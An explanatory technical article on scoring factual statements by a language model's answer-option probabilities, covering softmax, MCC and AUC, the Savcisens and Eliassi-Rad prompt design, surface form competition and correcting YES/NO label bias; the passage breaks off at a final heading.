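# Judging factual statements by a language model's answer-option probabilities

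## Background: token probabilities, truth labels and ways of scoring them

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Researchers can use one to judge factual statements without having it generate an answer. They put a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into a prompt, list the permitted answers ("true", "false", "neither") and read the probability that the model assigns to each answer as the next piece of text. These are the option probabilities, and the label derived from them is the verdict. The method is zero-shot, meaning that it uses no worked examples in the prompt, only instructions, and no training on labelled statements. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which open models provide.

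Language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers have trouble telling them apart. Judging statements by a model's answer-option probabilities is meant to help with this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested the method on 16 open models with statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They compared it with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally.

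### From a text to a probability for every next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word (in practice, every next token). For example, after "so long and thanks for", "all" and "everything" should get high probabilities and "wasn't" a low one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write this as $P_M(\tau \mid x)$, the probability, according to model $M$, that token $\tau$ continues the text $x$. These probabilities add up to 1 over the whole vocabulary.

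The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Each layer of the model then computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. For a text of $L$ tokens, each layer produces a table of $L$ rows and $d$ columns. Probes use these tables as input, while the option-probability method uses only the probabilities the model outputs after the last layer.

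To get from the last layer to a prediction, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a large matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) calls this step unembedding. The multiplication gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits $u_1, u_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

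$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "so long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Under softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. The logit of "all" is 0.3 higher than that of "the", so "all" is $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ times as probable. But a token's probability depends on the logits of all the tokens. If a fifth word with a high logit were added to the list, the probability of "all" would drop below 0.44 even though its logit had not changed. An option can therefore have a low probability because another option has a higher logit, or because the model put most of its probability on tokens that are not options.

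A chatbot writes by repeatedly drawing a token from this distribution and adding it to the text. The judging method uses the probabilities without drawing a token, so its result is not random. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the same idea with sentiment. They give the model the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". Using "true" and "false" instead gives a crude truth judge.

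### Base models and chat models

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern language model into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model. Instruction tuning then trains it on instructions paired with suitable responses. Preference alignment trains it to produce responses that people or another model preferred to alternatives. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear right answer, such as mathematics. A chat model is a base model that has been through some or all of the later stages so that it can follow instructions and hold a conversation.

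Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested seven base models, which they call "default" models, and nine chat models, including two Llama models tuned on biomedical data. The pairing between the groups is close but not exact. The base model Llama-3-8B is paired with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released three months later, so a difference between the two may not come from chat training alone. All 16 models date from 2024 and have roughly 3 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad caution that their results may not hold for much larger models or for closed ones.

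A base model has not been trained specifically to answer questions. It often answers them anyway, because its training text contains many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. Its next-token probabilities primarily measure how text tends to continue. Jurafsky and Martin list things a model can learn from prediction, including the square root of 4, who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and the continuation "he" after "The professor said that". The first two are facts and the third is a habit of writers, but the training procedure does not distinguish between them.

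### Two things a verdict could track

A veracity classifier is any procedure that labels a statement as true or false or, in the three-way version, as true, false or neither. Such a classifier can be built from option probabilities or from probes. With either kind, it is easy to overlook what the label is supposed to be right about.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can see that it is false, since Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. But the map does not show what a given model has learned, and Bissau may never have come up in its training. A classifier could aim at the facts of the world, or it could aim at what the model has learned about them. The two aims call for different labels as soon as the model's learning departs from the map:

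| What the model learned in training | Right label, judged by the map | Right label, judged by what the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau | false | false |
| Nothing about Bissau | false | neither |
| Bissau is in Congo (an error in the text) | false | true |

The middle row is the most problematic. Suppose a model gives "false" a high probability whenever a statement contains an unfamiliar name. Its verdict on Bissau is correct according to the map, so it gets full credit for a fact it never learned, but the verdict is a mistake when judged by what the model learned. The scoring is reversed in the bottom row, where a verdict of "true" is wrong about Africa but matches what the model learned.

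Bissau is a capital city and has probably appeared in the training text of all 16 models. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad took only 700 of their 1,400 city names from the most populous cities. They drew the other 700 at random from the remaining cities with at least 30,000 inhabitants, and a model with 3 billion parameters could easily have retained nothing about some of those.

What a score measures depends on who supplied the labels. People assign them from databases and reference works, so the labels follow human knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that earlier work on probes treated these labels as if they also described the model's knowledge, and they count this among three flawed assumptions in the field. The assumption is hard to avoid because developers seldom disclose exactly what went into the training text, and no simple test establishes what a model retained from it. For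 the "neither" label, the two researchers partly avoided the problem by inventing cities, drugs and words that no model can have learned about. Their true and false statements still carry labels from a geographical database, a drug database and a dictionary. A high score on those statements shows agreement with the facts, but treating it as a measure of what the model has learned requires assuming that the model learned those facts.

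*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), in which models judge their own answers, draws a related distinction between whether an answer is correct by accepted truth and whether a particular model can answer the question. The second can at least be measured by asking the model the question many times and counting how often it is right. For example, one could repeatedly ask which country Bissau is in. If the answers scatter over a dozen countries, the model has probably not learned the fact, however it judges the statement about Congo.

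### Right labels

The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of statements labeled correctly. Accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 240 of 300 statements are false, a classifier that labels every statement false is 80% accurate, even though it can't distinguish true statements from false ones.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the predicted labels go together with the true ones. For any number of classes it is

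$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{h\,n - \sum_k v_k r_k}{\sqrt{n^2 - \sum_k v_k^2}\;\sqrt{n^2 - \sum_k r_k^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of statements, $h$ the number of correct verdicts (hits), $v_k$ the number of times the classifier gave label $k$, and $r_k$ the number of statements whose right label is $k$. The sum $\sum_k v_k r_k$, divided by $n$, is the number of hits one would expect after shuffling the verdicts at random among the statements. The numerator thus counts only what the classifier achieves beyond a shuffle, and the denominator scales the result so that a perfect classifier gets 1. A score of 0 is no better than chance. Negative scores are possible, though with three classes the minimum usually lies above −1.

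In an invented example, a classifier labels 300 statements, of which 100 are true, 100 are false and 100 are neither. It labels all the false statements correctly, along with 60 of the true ones and 30 of those that are neither. It labels the rest false.

| Right label | Called true | Called false | Called neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100 |
| False | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
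| Neither | 0 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 60 | 210 | 30 | 300 |

There are 190 correct verdicts, so accuracy is 63%. For the MCC, $h\,n$ is 190 × 300 = 57,000 and $\sum_k v_k r_k$ is 100 × (60 + 210 + 30) = 30,000, which leaves 27,000 in the numerator. The squared verdict totals add up to 48,600 and the squared class totals to 30,000, so

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{27{,}000}{\sqrt{(90{,}000 - 48{,}600)(90{,}000 - 30{,}000)}} = \frac{27{,}000}{49{,}840} \approx 0.54$$

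A classifier that called all 300 statements false would have 0 in both the numerator and the denominator, which by convention is scored as 0. The MCC therefore gives no credit for always choosing the same label, but a milder preference for one label can still raise the score. A second classifier that also gets 190 verdicts right but uses each label exactly 100 times has the same numerator of 27,000, a denominator of 60,000 and an MCC of 0.45. The classifier with the strong preference for "false" makes the same number of mistakes but scores higher. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) derives this effect for two classes, showing that when the error rates of two systems add up to the same amount, the MCC is higher for the system with the more lopsided decisions.

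That caveat matters for option probabilities because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that models judged this way tend to overuse one label. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, answered "false" too often. A confusion matrix, which tabulates the right labels against the model's verdicts, shows this bias, but a single MCC value does not.

### Right order and right probabilities

Accuracy and MCC are calculated from the final labels alone, while AUC (area under the curve) uses the probabilities behind them. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means the ordering is no better than random. It compares only two groups at a time, so a three-way task must first be split into two-way comparisons.

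A classifier can rank statements perfectly and still label them badly. Suppose a model chooses between "true" and "false" for six statements. It gives "true" probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 for the three true statements, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for the three false ones. A cut-off of 0.5 labels all six "false", so accuracy is 50% and the MCC is 0. But the AUC is 1, because every true statement has a higher probability than every false one, and lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would make all six labels correct. A poor MCC with a high AUC therefore means that the probabilities separate true statements from false ones well, but the cut-off is in the wrong place.

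A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% are correct. Calibration and ordering can each be good when the other is poor. A classifier that gives 50% to every statement in an evenly split set is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is only 0.5. The six statements above are in perfect order, but the three true ones received an average of only 35% for "true". Kadavath and colleagues describe the AUC as "indifferent to calibration". They also use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), which depends on both ordering and calibration. Lower scores are better, and always giving 50% on two-option questions scores 0.25.

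Labels can also be right while the probabilities are wrong. Dividing all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying softmax changes how spread out the probabilities are but not their order. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at a temperature of 1, 0.95 at 0.1 and 0.27 at 10. It is the most probable word each time, so a verdict based on the top option would stay the same even though the apparent confidence changes greatly.

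Calibration also has to be checked against labels, and in practice these again come from the map. The two targets of a verdict are closer together for calibration than for accuracy. If the only options are "true" and "false", and about half of the statements about a set of cities are true, a model that has learned nothing about those cities can be well calibrated by giving each statement a probability near 50%. That probability matches the map's frequencies and also reflects the model's ignorance, which a label of "true" or "false" alone could not do.

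## How option probabilities are turned into a verdict

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad present every statement as a multiple-choice question with six numbered options and base the verdict on how probable the model makes each number as the next token. If the model puts most of its probability outside the first four options, they record an abstention instead of a verdict.

### The prompt and its six options

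Base models receive the prompt as one continuous text. It starts with the question "Is the following statement correct?" and the statement itself, such as "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco." The six options come next, followed by a request to respond with the corresponding number. The text breaks off after "The final answer is", so the most natural continuation is a digit. In the first version of the study, from June 2025, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad worded the options like this:

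| Number | Option | Counts towards | Number in the shuffled prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The statement is correct. | true | 2 |
| 2 | The statement is incorrect. | false | 6 |
| 3 | I do not have sufficient knowledge. | neither | 4 |
| 4 | The statement is too ambiguous. | neither | 5 |
| 5 | All of the above. | abstention | 1 |
| 6 | None of the above. | abstention | 3 |

The last column shows a variant for testing whether the numbers themselves matter. It keeps the six lines in the same order, so "above" still makes sense, but gives each line a different number.

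For most chat models, the researchers put general instructions in a system message, which comes before the user's message. The instructions describe the model as an expert in fact-checking and ask for a number. The user's message contains the question, the statement and the options. The researchers also write the first four words of the model's reply, "The final answer is", and the model continues from there. Google's Gemma chat models do not accept system messages, so the researchers put the instructions at the top of the user's message instead. The prompts for base models do not describe them as experts, so part of any difference between base and chat models could come from the prompt.

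Two options count towards "neither" because a model can lack grounds for a verdict in two ways. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement $\phi$ neither true nor false for a model if what the model has learned, $K_M$, supports both the statement and its negation too weakly:

$$P(\phi \mid K_M) < \zeta \quad \text{and} \quad P(\neg\phi \mid K_M) < \xi$$

Here $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are thresholds for sufficient support. A model may fall below both because it has learned nothing about the subject (option 3) or because the statement is too vague to have a definite truth value (option 4). Option 3 is the better answer to the study's neither statements, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because the names in them are invented. Adding the two options' probabilities gives a model credit for either answer, but the sum doesn't show which one was more probable.

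Options 5 and 6 are sanity checks. Choosing "All of the above" would make a statement both correct and incorrect, so the researchers take it as a sign that the model has not followed the instructions. They treat "None of the above" the same way, although a model that recognizes Staakess as an invented name could reasonably reject all four substantive options. The statement isn't correct, and it arguably isn't incorrect either, because there is no city to locate. It also isn't ambiguous, and the model doesn't lack knowledge if it knows the city is invented. The scoring rule still counts this answer as an abstention.

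### From six probabilities to one label

Let $[1]$ stand for the token of the number 1, and so on, and let $P$ be the model's next-token probability after reading the instruction and the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define the probability of each label, $G$, as

$$G(\text{true}) = P([1]), \qquad G(\text{false}) = P([2]), \qquad G(\text{neither}) = P([3]) + P([4])$$

$$G(\text{abstain}) = 1 - P([1]) - P([2]) - P([3]) - P([4])$$

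The abstention term includes options 5 and 6 and every other token in the vocabulary. The four values of $G$ always add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model gives 0.31 to [1], 0.42 to [2], 0.09 to [3] and 0.06 to [4], which leaves 0.12 for everything else. "True" gets 0.31, "false" gets 0.42 and "neither" gets 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15, so the verdict is "false". Dividing each by their total of 0.88 gives probabilities for the three labels alone, which are 0.35 for "true", 0.48 for "false" and 0.17 for "neither".

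Rescaling keeps the labels in the same order but hides how much probability they had originally. If another model gave 0.004 to [1], 0.006 to [2] and the remaining 0.99 to tokens that are not options, the rescaled values would be 0.40 and 0.60. These look like a mild leaning towards "false", although the model was almost certain to write something other than an answer. The abstention rule is meant to catch such cases.

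Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad treat a model as abstaining when it concentrates "most of its probability mass" outside the first four options, meaning more than half. One could also treat abstention as a fourth label and choose the label with the highest probability. The two rules disagree when the leftover probability is below one half but larger than the probability of any other label. For example, if "true" has 0.20, "false" 0.25, "neither" 0.15 and everything else 0.40, the majority rule gives a verdict of "false" and the highest-probability rule gives no verdict. Anyone repeating the study has to choose one rule, since the choice affects how many weak verdicts count.

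Scoring "neither" as the sum of options [3] and [4] can change the verdict. Suppose a model gives 0.30 to [1], 0.20 to [2], 0.22 to [3] and 0.16 to [4]. Taking the most probable token, [1], would label the statement correct, but "neither" totals 0.38 and becomes the verdict. A model that spread its probability evenly over the first four options would give "neither" 0.50 and the other labels 0.25 each. That is a sensible default for a model without any information, but it also gives "neither" an initial advantage unrelated to the statement.

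Abstentions lower the score. For methods that can abstain, the researchers use a weighted MCC, which multiplies the ordinary MCC by the share of statements that received a verdict:

$$\text{W-MCC} = \mathrm{MCC} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{abstentions}}{\text{all statements}}\right)$$

A model with an MCC of 0.54 that abstains on a fifth of the statements gets the same score, 0.43, as a model with an MCC of 0.43 that answers everything. The two would behave very differently in use, so it helps to look at the abstention rate separately. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad have published their code and the scores for every model, dataset and prompt wording, so others can check the verdicts without running the models.

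### Other ways to ask and to score

The numbered list is one of several designs. A slight variant replaces "correct" and "incorrect" with "true" and "false" in the question and the options but keeps the numbers as answers. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this wording along with the shuffled numbers. Shuffling changes the formulas: $G(\text{true})$ becomes $P([2])$, $G(\text{false})$ becomes $P([6])$ and $G(\text{neither})$ becomes $P([4]) + P([5])$. Changes this small can alter the scores considerably, although a model that went only by the content of the options would give the same verdicts either way.

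A more direct design has the model answer with a word, such as "True" or "False", or "Yes" or "No". The model then no longer has to match an answer to a number. With only two options, the result depends on a single quantity, the margin $m$, which is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Rescaled over the two options, the probability of "True" is

$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

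A margin of 0 gives a rescaled probability of 0.5, where the verdict switches. If the model in the worked example had put 0.31 on "True" and 0.42 on "False", the margin would be $\ln(0.31/0.42) \approx -0.30$ and the rescaled probability of "True" would be $0.31/(0.31+0.42) \approx 0.42$. The drawback of this format is that it has no option for "don't know". A margin near 0 may come from a lack of information, conflicting information or a strong preference for one word that cancels the evidence. Kadavath and colleagues' measure P(True) comes from a two-option question of this kind.

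Letters work like numbers, except that "A" is also an English word, so a model may give it probability as the start of a phrase such as "A statement like this". Fixing the words just before the answer reduces this risk.

It is also possible to score the full text of each option. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

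$$P(t_1 \dots t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Longer texts tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. Suppose "The statement is correct." has five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and "I do not have sufficient knowledge." has seven with 0.6 each. The products are 0.031 and 0.028, so the verdict is "true". If the score is instead the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for length, the second text scores higher (0.6 against 0.5) and the verdict becomes "neither". The number of tokens also varies between models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that Llama-3 and Mistral split "Albania" into three tokens, while Gemma uses one.

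The last variant doesn't use token probabilities. Instead, the user asks the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence is itself generated text and can vary from one reply to the next. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, compared stated confidence with the probability of the model's full answer, and with several trained methods, on open-ended questions. Across 12 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, stated confidence beat the other methods least often. That count is somewhat unfair, because only one of the four prompt styles asked for a confidence, but stated confidence also had the worst calibration at every level of accuracy. Xia and colleagues cite earlier work that found stated confidence generally better calibrated than a model's probabilities, so the ranking may depend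 on the models and the questions.

### When one answer has several wordings

Reading a single token for each answer assumes that the model would express that answer with that token. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that this can fail because different strings for the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. If only one of those strings is a listed option, the probability of the others isn't counted toward the answer. A correct answer with many common synonyms can then score lower than a wrong answer with none.

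*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a formula for the loss. For each option $\ell$ in the list $\mathcal{L}$, let $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ be the set of all strings that mean the same thing, including $\ell$ itself. The total amount of surface form competition is

$$\mathrm{SFC}(\mathcal{L}, x) = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \big( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

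This is hard to compute in full because nobody has a complete list of synonyms. But if the total probability of all strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the competition cannot have changed the winner, because adding all of that probability to the runner-up would still leave it behind.

The worked example narrowly fails this test. "False" leads "true" by 0.42 − 0.31 = 0.11, but a probability of 0.12 lies outside the first four options. If all of that 0.12 were on other ways of saying "correct", "true" would have 0.43 and would win. However, some of it is probably on options 5 and 6, which are separate answers. If those two options together hold more than 0.01, the other wordings cannot change the verdict.

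Numbered options reduce the problem of one answer having several wordings, because the prompt lists the allowed answers, but they do not remove it. A model might still continue with "one", "option 1" or "correct", and depending on the tokenizer, the digit may exist both with and without a leading space. With word answers, the variants include "true", "True", "TRUE", "correct" and "yes". The most direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings one can think of for each label before comparing the labels. Including the variants of one answer but omitting a common variant of the other would introduce a new bias.

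Holtzman and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which adjusts each option for how likely it was before the model read the particular question. The adjusted score is

$$\frac{P(\text{option} \mid \text{task and question})}{P(\text{option} \mid \text{task alone})}$$

Suppose a question's right answer is "whirlpool bath" and its wrong answer is "puddle". A model might give them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, with most of the remaining probability on other words for a bath. If it gives them 0.001 and 0.01 when the prompt contains only the general task, dividing the first pair by the second produces adjusted scores of 20 and 3, and the right answer wins. (These numbers are again invented.) For true and false statements, the equivalent method divides the probability of each label by its probability when the prompt contains no statement, which also counters a general preference for one of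 the labels.

Another approach is to get the model to put more of its probability on the listed options. This shrinks the leftover probability and makes the test above easier to pass. But it doesn't guarantee better answers, as the title of *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* indicates. The added probability can go to a wrong option.

### When the first token and the written answer differ

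Chat models often start a reply with something other than the answer, such as "The statement", "Sure" or "I", and give their choice several words later. At the first position, the option tokens are then less likely than these openings, and the most probable option may differ from the one the model goes on to write.

*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token choices with written answers on multiple-choice questions and concluded that the first-token choices "heavily" misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write. The problem is worst on sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer. The listed options don't include a refusal, so when the model refuses, a method that always picks the most probable option reports a choice the model never makes. First-token choices also depended more on the format of the prompt and favored particular options more strongly than the written answers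 did.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), altered the questions and found that written answers were more stable than answers taken from first-token probabilities. The two methods were about equally stable only for Mistral, the one tested model whose first token matched its written answer. The paper recommends reading the text a model writes and not relying on first-token probabilities alone.

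How far this applies to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's verdicts is less clear. The researchers start the chat models' replies with "The final answer is" and read the token that follows. This rules out openings such as "Sure" and makes a digit much more likely. If a model still strongly favors some other continuation, the abstention rule applies. I therefore expect a smaller mismatch than in a test that uses the true first token of a reply.

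The model may also continue supplied words with an answer it would not have reached in a reply of its own. The direct check is to have each model write full replies to a sample of the statements and count how often those replies agree with the verdicts.

### Access to the probabilities, and models that reason first

For chat models, the method requires being able to set the start of the reply and read the token probabilities. Open models allow both. Commercial interfaces vary by provider and model. Some return only text, while others also return the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens.

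A short list of the most probable tokens is often enough to determine the verdict. Suppose an interface returns only the top three tokens for the worked example: [2] with 0.42, [1] with 0.31 and [3] with 0.09. Option 4 cannot have more than 0.09, or it would have made the list. "Neither" therefore has at most 0.18, and the verdict is still "false". The first four options have a total probability of at least 0.82, which rules out an abstention.

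If the interface returns only text, one can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times at a temperature of 1 and counting the answers. This is much less precise than reading the probabilities directly. With 100 replies, the gap of 0.11 between "false" and "true" has a standard error of about 0.085, so the wrong label would receive more replies roughly one time in ten. With 1,000 replies, the standard error falls to 0.027 and this error becomes very unlikely, but each statement then requires 1,000 queries instead of the one needed with an open model.

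Models that reason before they answer complicate matters further. Reading the options straight after the prompt skips the reasoning, so the verdict reflects what the model would say without it. Reading them after the reasoning gives a probability that depends on the particular text $r$ the model has just written. If that text ends by concluding that the statement is false, the probability of "false" will usually be close to 1, however doubtful the model's route to that conclusion was. The overall probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning texts the model could have produced:

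$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

It is impossible to add up all possible texts, but a sample gives an estimate. For example, a model might reason about the same statement 20 times, giving "false" a probability of 0.99 in 13 runs and "true" a probability of 0.99 in the other 7, which leaves 0.01 for "false". The average for "false" is 0.65, whereas any single run would have suggested near certainty one way or the other. A verdict based on a single run would also be partly random, coming out as "true" about a third of the time.

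## Label bias, prompt wording and how far they can be corrected

With two answer options, such as YES and NO, a verdict depends on how the model ranks the statements and on the cutoff where its answer switches. The ranking comes from the margin (the logit of YES minus that of NO), and the cutoff is a margin of zero. The ranking can be good even when zero is a poor cutoff, and vice versa.

The offset measures how far the average margin lies from the switching point. Its unit is the standard deviation of the margins, because a shift of 3 changes most verdicts if the margins typically differ by 1 and very few if they differ by 30:

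$$\text{offset} = \frac{\text{mean of the margins}}{\text{standard deviation of the margins}}$$

Here are invented margins (YES minus NO) for two models and six statements:

| | Three true statements | Three false statements | Offset | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0, 4.5, 4.0 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 | 3.2 | 3 of 6 |
| Model A, after subtracting 3.5 | 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 | −0.5, −1.0, −1.5 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
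| Model B | 1.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 1.0, −0.5, −1.0 | 0 | 4 of 6 |

Model A answers YES to all six statements with apparent confidence. Even its lowest margin, 2.0, corresponds to a rescaled probability of 0.88 for YES. But it ranks every true statement above every false one, so subtracting the average margin makes all six verdicts correct. Model B has no offset to remove. Its AUC is only 0.56, and no other switching point would give it more than four correct verdicts.

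### A model that always answers YES

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports a real case much like Model A. It uses 600 short arguments, made by filling in 30 logical structures with 20 different subjects each. Each argument has a conclusion that follows from its premises and an altered version that doesn't. The two versions differ by a single edit, usually an added or removed negation. The prompt lists the premises and one of the resulting 1,200 conclusions, asks whether the conclusion follows by logical deduction, and requests one word, YES or NO.

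This experiment tests logical inference rather than factual recall, since the premises contain everything needed for the answer. It shows how a good ranking can lead to bad verdicts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with statements about cities or medicines.

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters), answered YES all 1,200 times, for an accuracy of exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions that the researchers generated with fixed rules. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, accuracy fell to 38%. The model still mostly answered YES, and most of its few NO answers were on invalid conclusions, where YES was now correct.

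Yet the model's margins ranked the statements well, with an AUC of 0.887. The answers didn't reflect this because every margin was positive, with an offset of 4.6 standard deviations. If margins follow a bell curve, an offset that large puts only about two in a million below zero.

Villuri and colleagues then varied the prompt for five models from three families. Across the models, three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders gave 120 configurations. In the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the size of the offset grew, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.93 (−1 would mean that a larger offset always came with a lower accuracy). Beyond an offset of about 2, accuracy was near 50% however good the ranking was. This is expected if the scores follow a bell curve, because only 2% of values would then lie more than two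 standard deviations below the mean and get a NO answer. Even if all of those NO answers were right, accuracy on a balanced set would reach only 52%.

Some of this correlation is built in, because the sign of the margin determines the answer. The experiment's more informative finding is that rewording a prompt mostly didn't change the ranking. For a given model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as AUC. Over 18 prompts, for example, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy ranged from 87% to 92%, while its AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968.

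The scores that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report also varied with the wording of the instructions, apparently most for Qwen models. An offset that changes with the wording would explain this, but confirming it would require comparing AUCs across wordings.

Chat training doesn't seem to be the source of the offset. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an offset of 2.6, with an AUC of 0.91, and answered YES almost every time. The base version of the 4B model had an offset of only −0.2 and was 91.4% accurate. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset arises when small models are pretrained and disappears with scale. But they tested no model above 8 billion parameters, and they prompted the base models in a different format from the chat models.

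### Moving the switching point

If the ranking is good and the switching point is wrong, then changing one number should repair most of the damage. The researchers tried several ways of doing this with Qwen3-0.6B, along with two changes to how the model answers:

| Method | What it requires | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | nothing | 50.0% |
| One fitted threshold | labelled examples | 81.0% |
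| Median-centring | a batch of unlabelled examples and the share that are valid | 81.0% |
| Content-free correction | a placeholder such as "N/A" | 55.9% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | four labelled examples | 81.4% |
| Extended reasoning | up to 2,048 tokens of text before the answer | 90.2% |

The researchers fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. The best threshold was always close to 2.93. Since it worked on structures not used to fit it, the offset appears to be the same throughout a given prompt. The threshold transferred less well between phrasings. A threshold from another phrasing gave 77% to 83% when the two offsets were similar, and 63% to 75% when they differed by two standard deviations.

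Median-centring subtracts the median margin from every margin, which labels half of the conclusions valid. It needs no individual labels, but it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. On a set where 90% were valid, it would mislabel at least 40% of the conclusions.

The worked examples had almost the same effect as the new threshold. With four examples in the prompt, the offset dropped from 4.64 to 0.01, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The rank correlation between the margins with and without the examples was 0.79, so the order of the individual conclusions changed somewhat more than one would expect from the AUCs. Still, most of the gain seems to have come from moving the switching point. Extended reasoning did better than any choice of threshold could, so the added text must have improved the ranking itself, though Villuri and colleagues do not establish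 how.

Content-free correction replaces the real input with a placeholder, treats the model's answer to it as pure bias and removes that bias from every verdict. It failed here because the estimated bias varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. The model's bias toward YES evidently depended on the prompt containing a real argument.

Larger models needed less correction. Qwen3-4B was 92.3% accurate when the researchers compared only its YES and NO logits, and a fitted threshold raised this to just 92.7%. When the models wrote their answers freely, the 8B model was less accurate than the 4B model (84.8% against 93.2%) because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. On its other replies it was 93.7% accurate. A threshold can't fix a reply that contains no answer, but comparing the 8B model's YES and NO logits avoids the problem and gave 94.3% accuracy. Option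 probabilities therefore have an advantage over written answers in this case, although comparing them could miss cases where the model was about to write something else.

### When the label is an arbitrary symbol

In the remaining 30 configurations, the answer labels were arbitrary letters, and the model had to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" otherwise. With one of the two option orders, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so the model separated supported from unsupported conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters.

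Moving the switching point doesn't help, since it leaves the order of the statements unchanged. After correction, accuracy was still about 50%. Swapping the two labels would work, but knowing that the swap is needed takes labelled examples, because a reversed ranking looks the same as a good one without them.

The numbered options in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's prompt may carry a similar risk, because a digit means "correct" or "incorrect" only through the list above it. Villuri and colleagues didn't test numbers, so this is an inference. The risk is probably smaller with numbered lists, since they are common in training data. A model that consistently swapped "correct" and "incorrect" would be easy to spot, because its MCC on the true and false statements would be strongly negative. A model that matched the digits to their meanings only some of the time would be harder to spot, because its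 results would look like those of a model with poor knowledge.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report that shuffling the option numbers appeared to lower the scores of chat models, which shouldn't happen if a model goes only by the content of the options. The drop could come from failing to match digits to options, from a preference for certain digits, or from the oddness of a list numbered out of order. Asking the same question with "True" and "False" as the answer tokens would help to separate these explanations.

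### Earlier accounts of label bias

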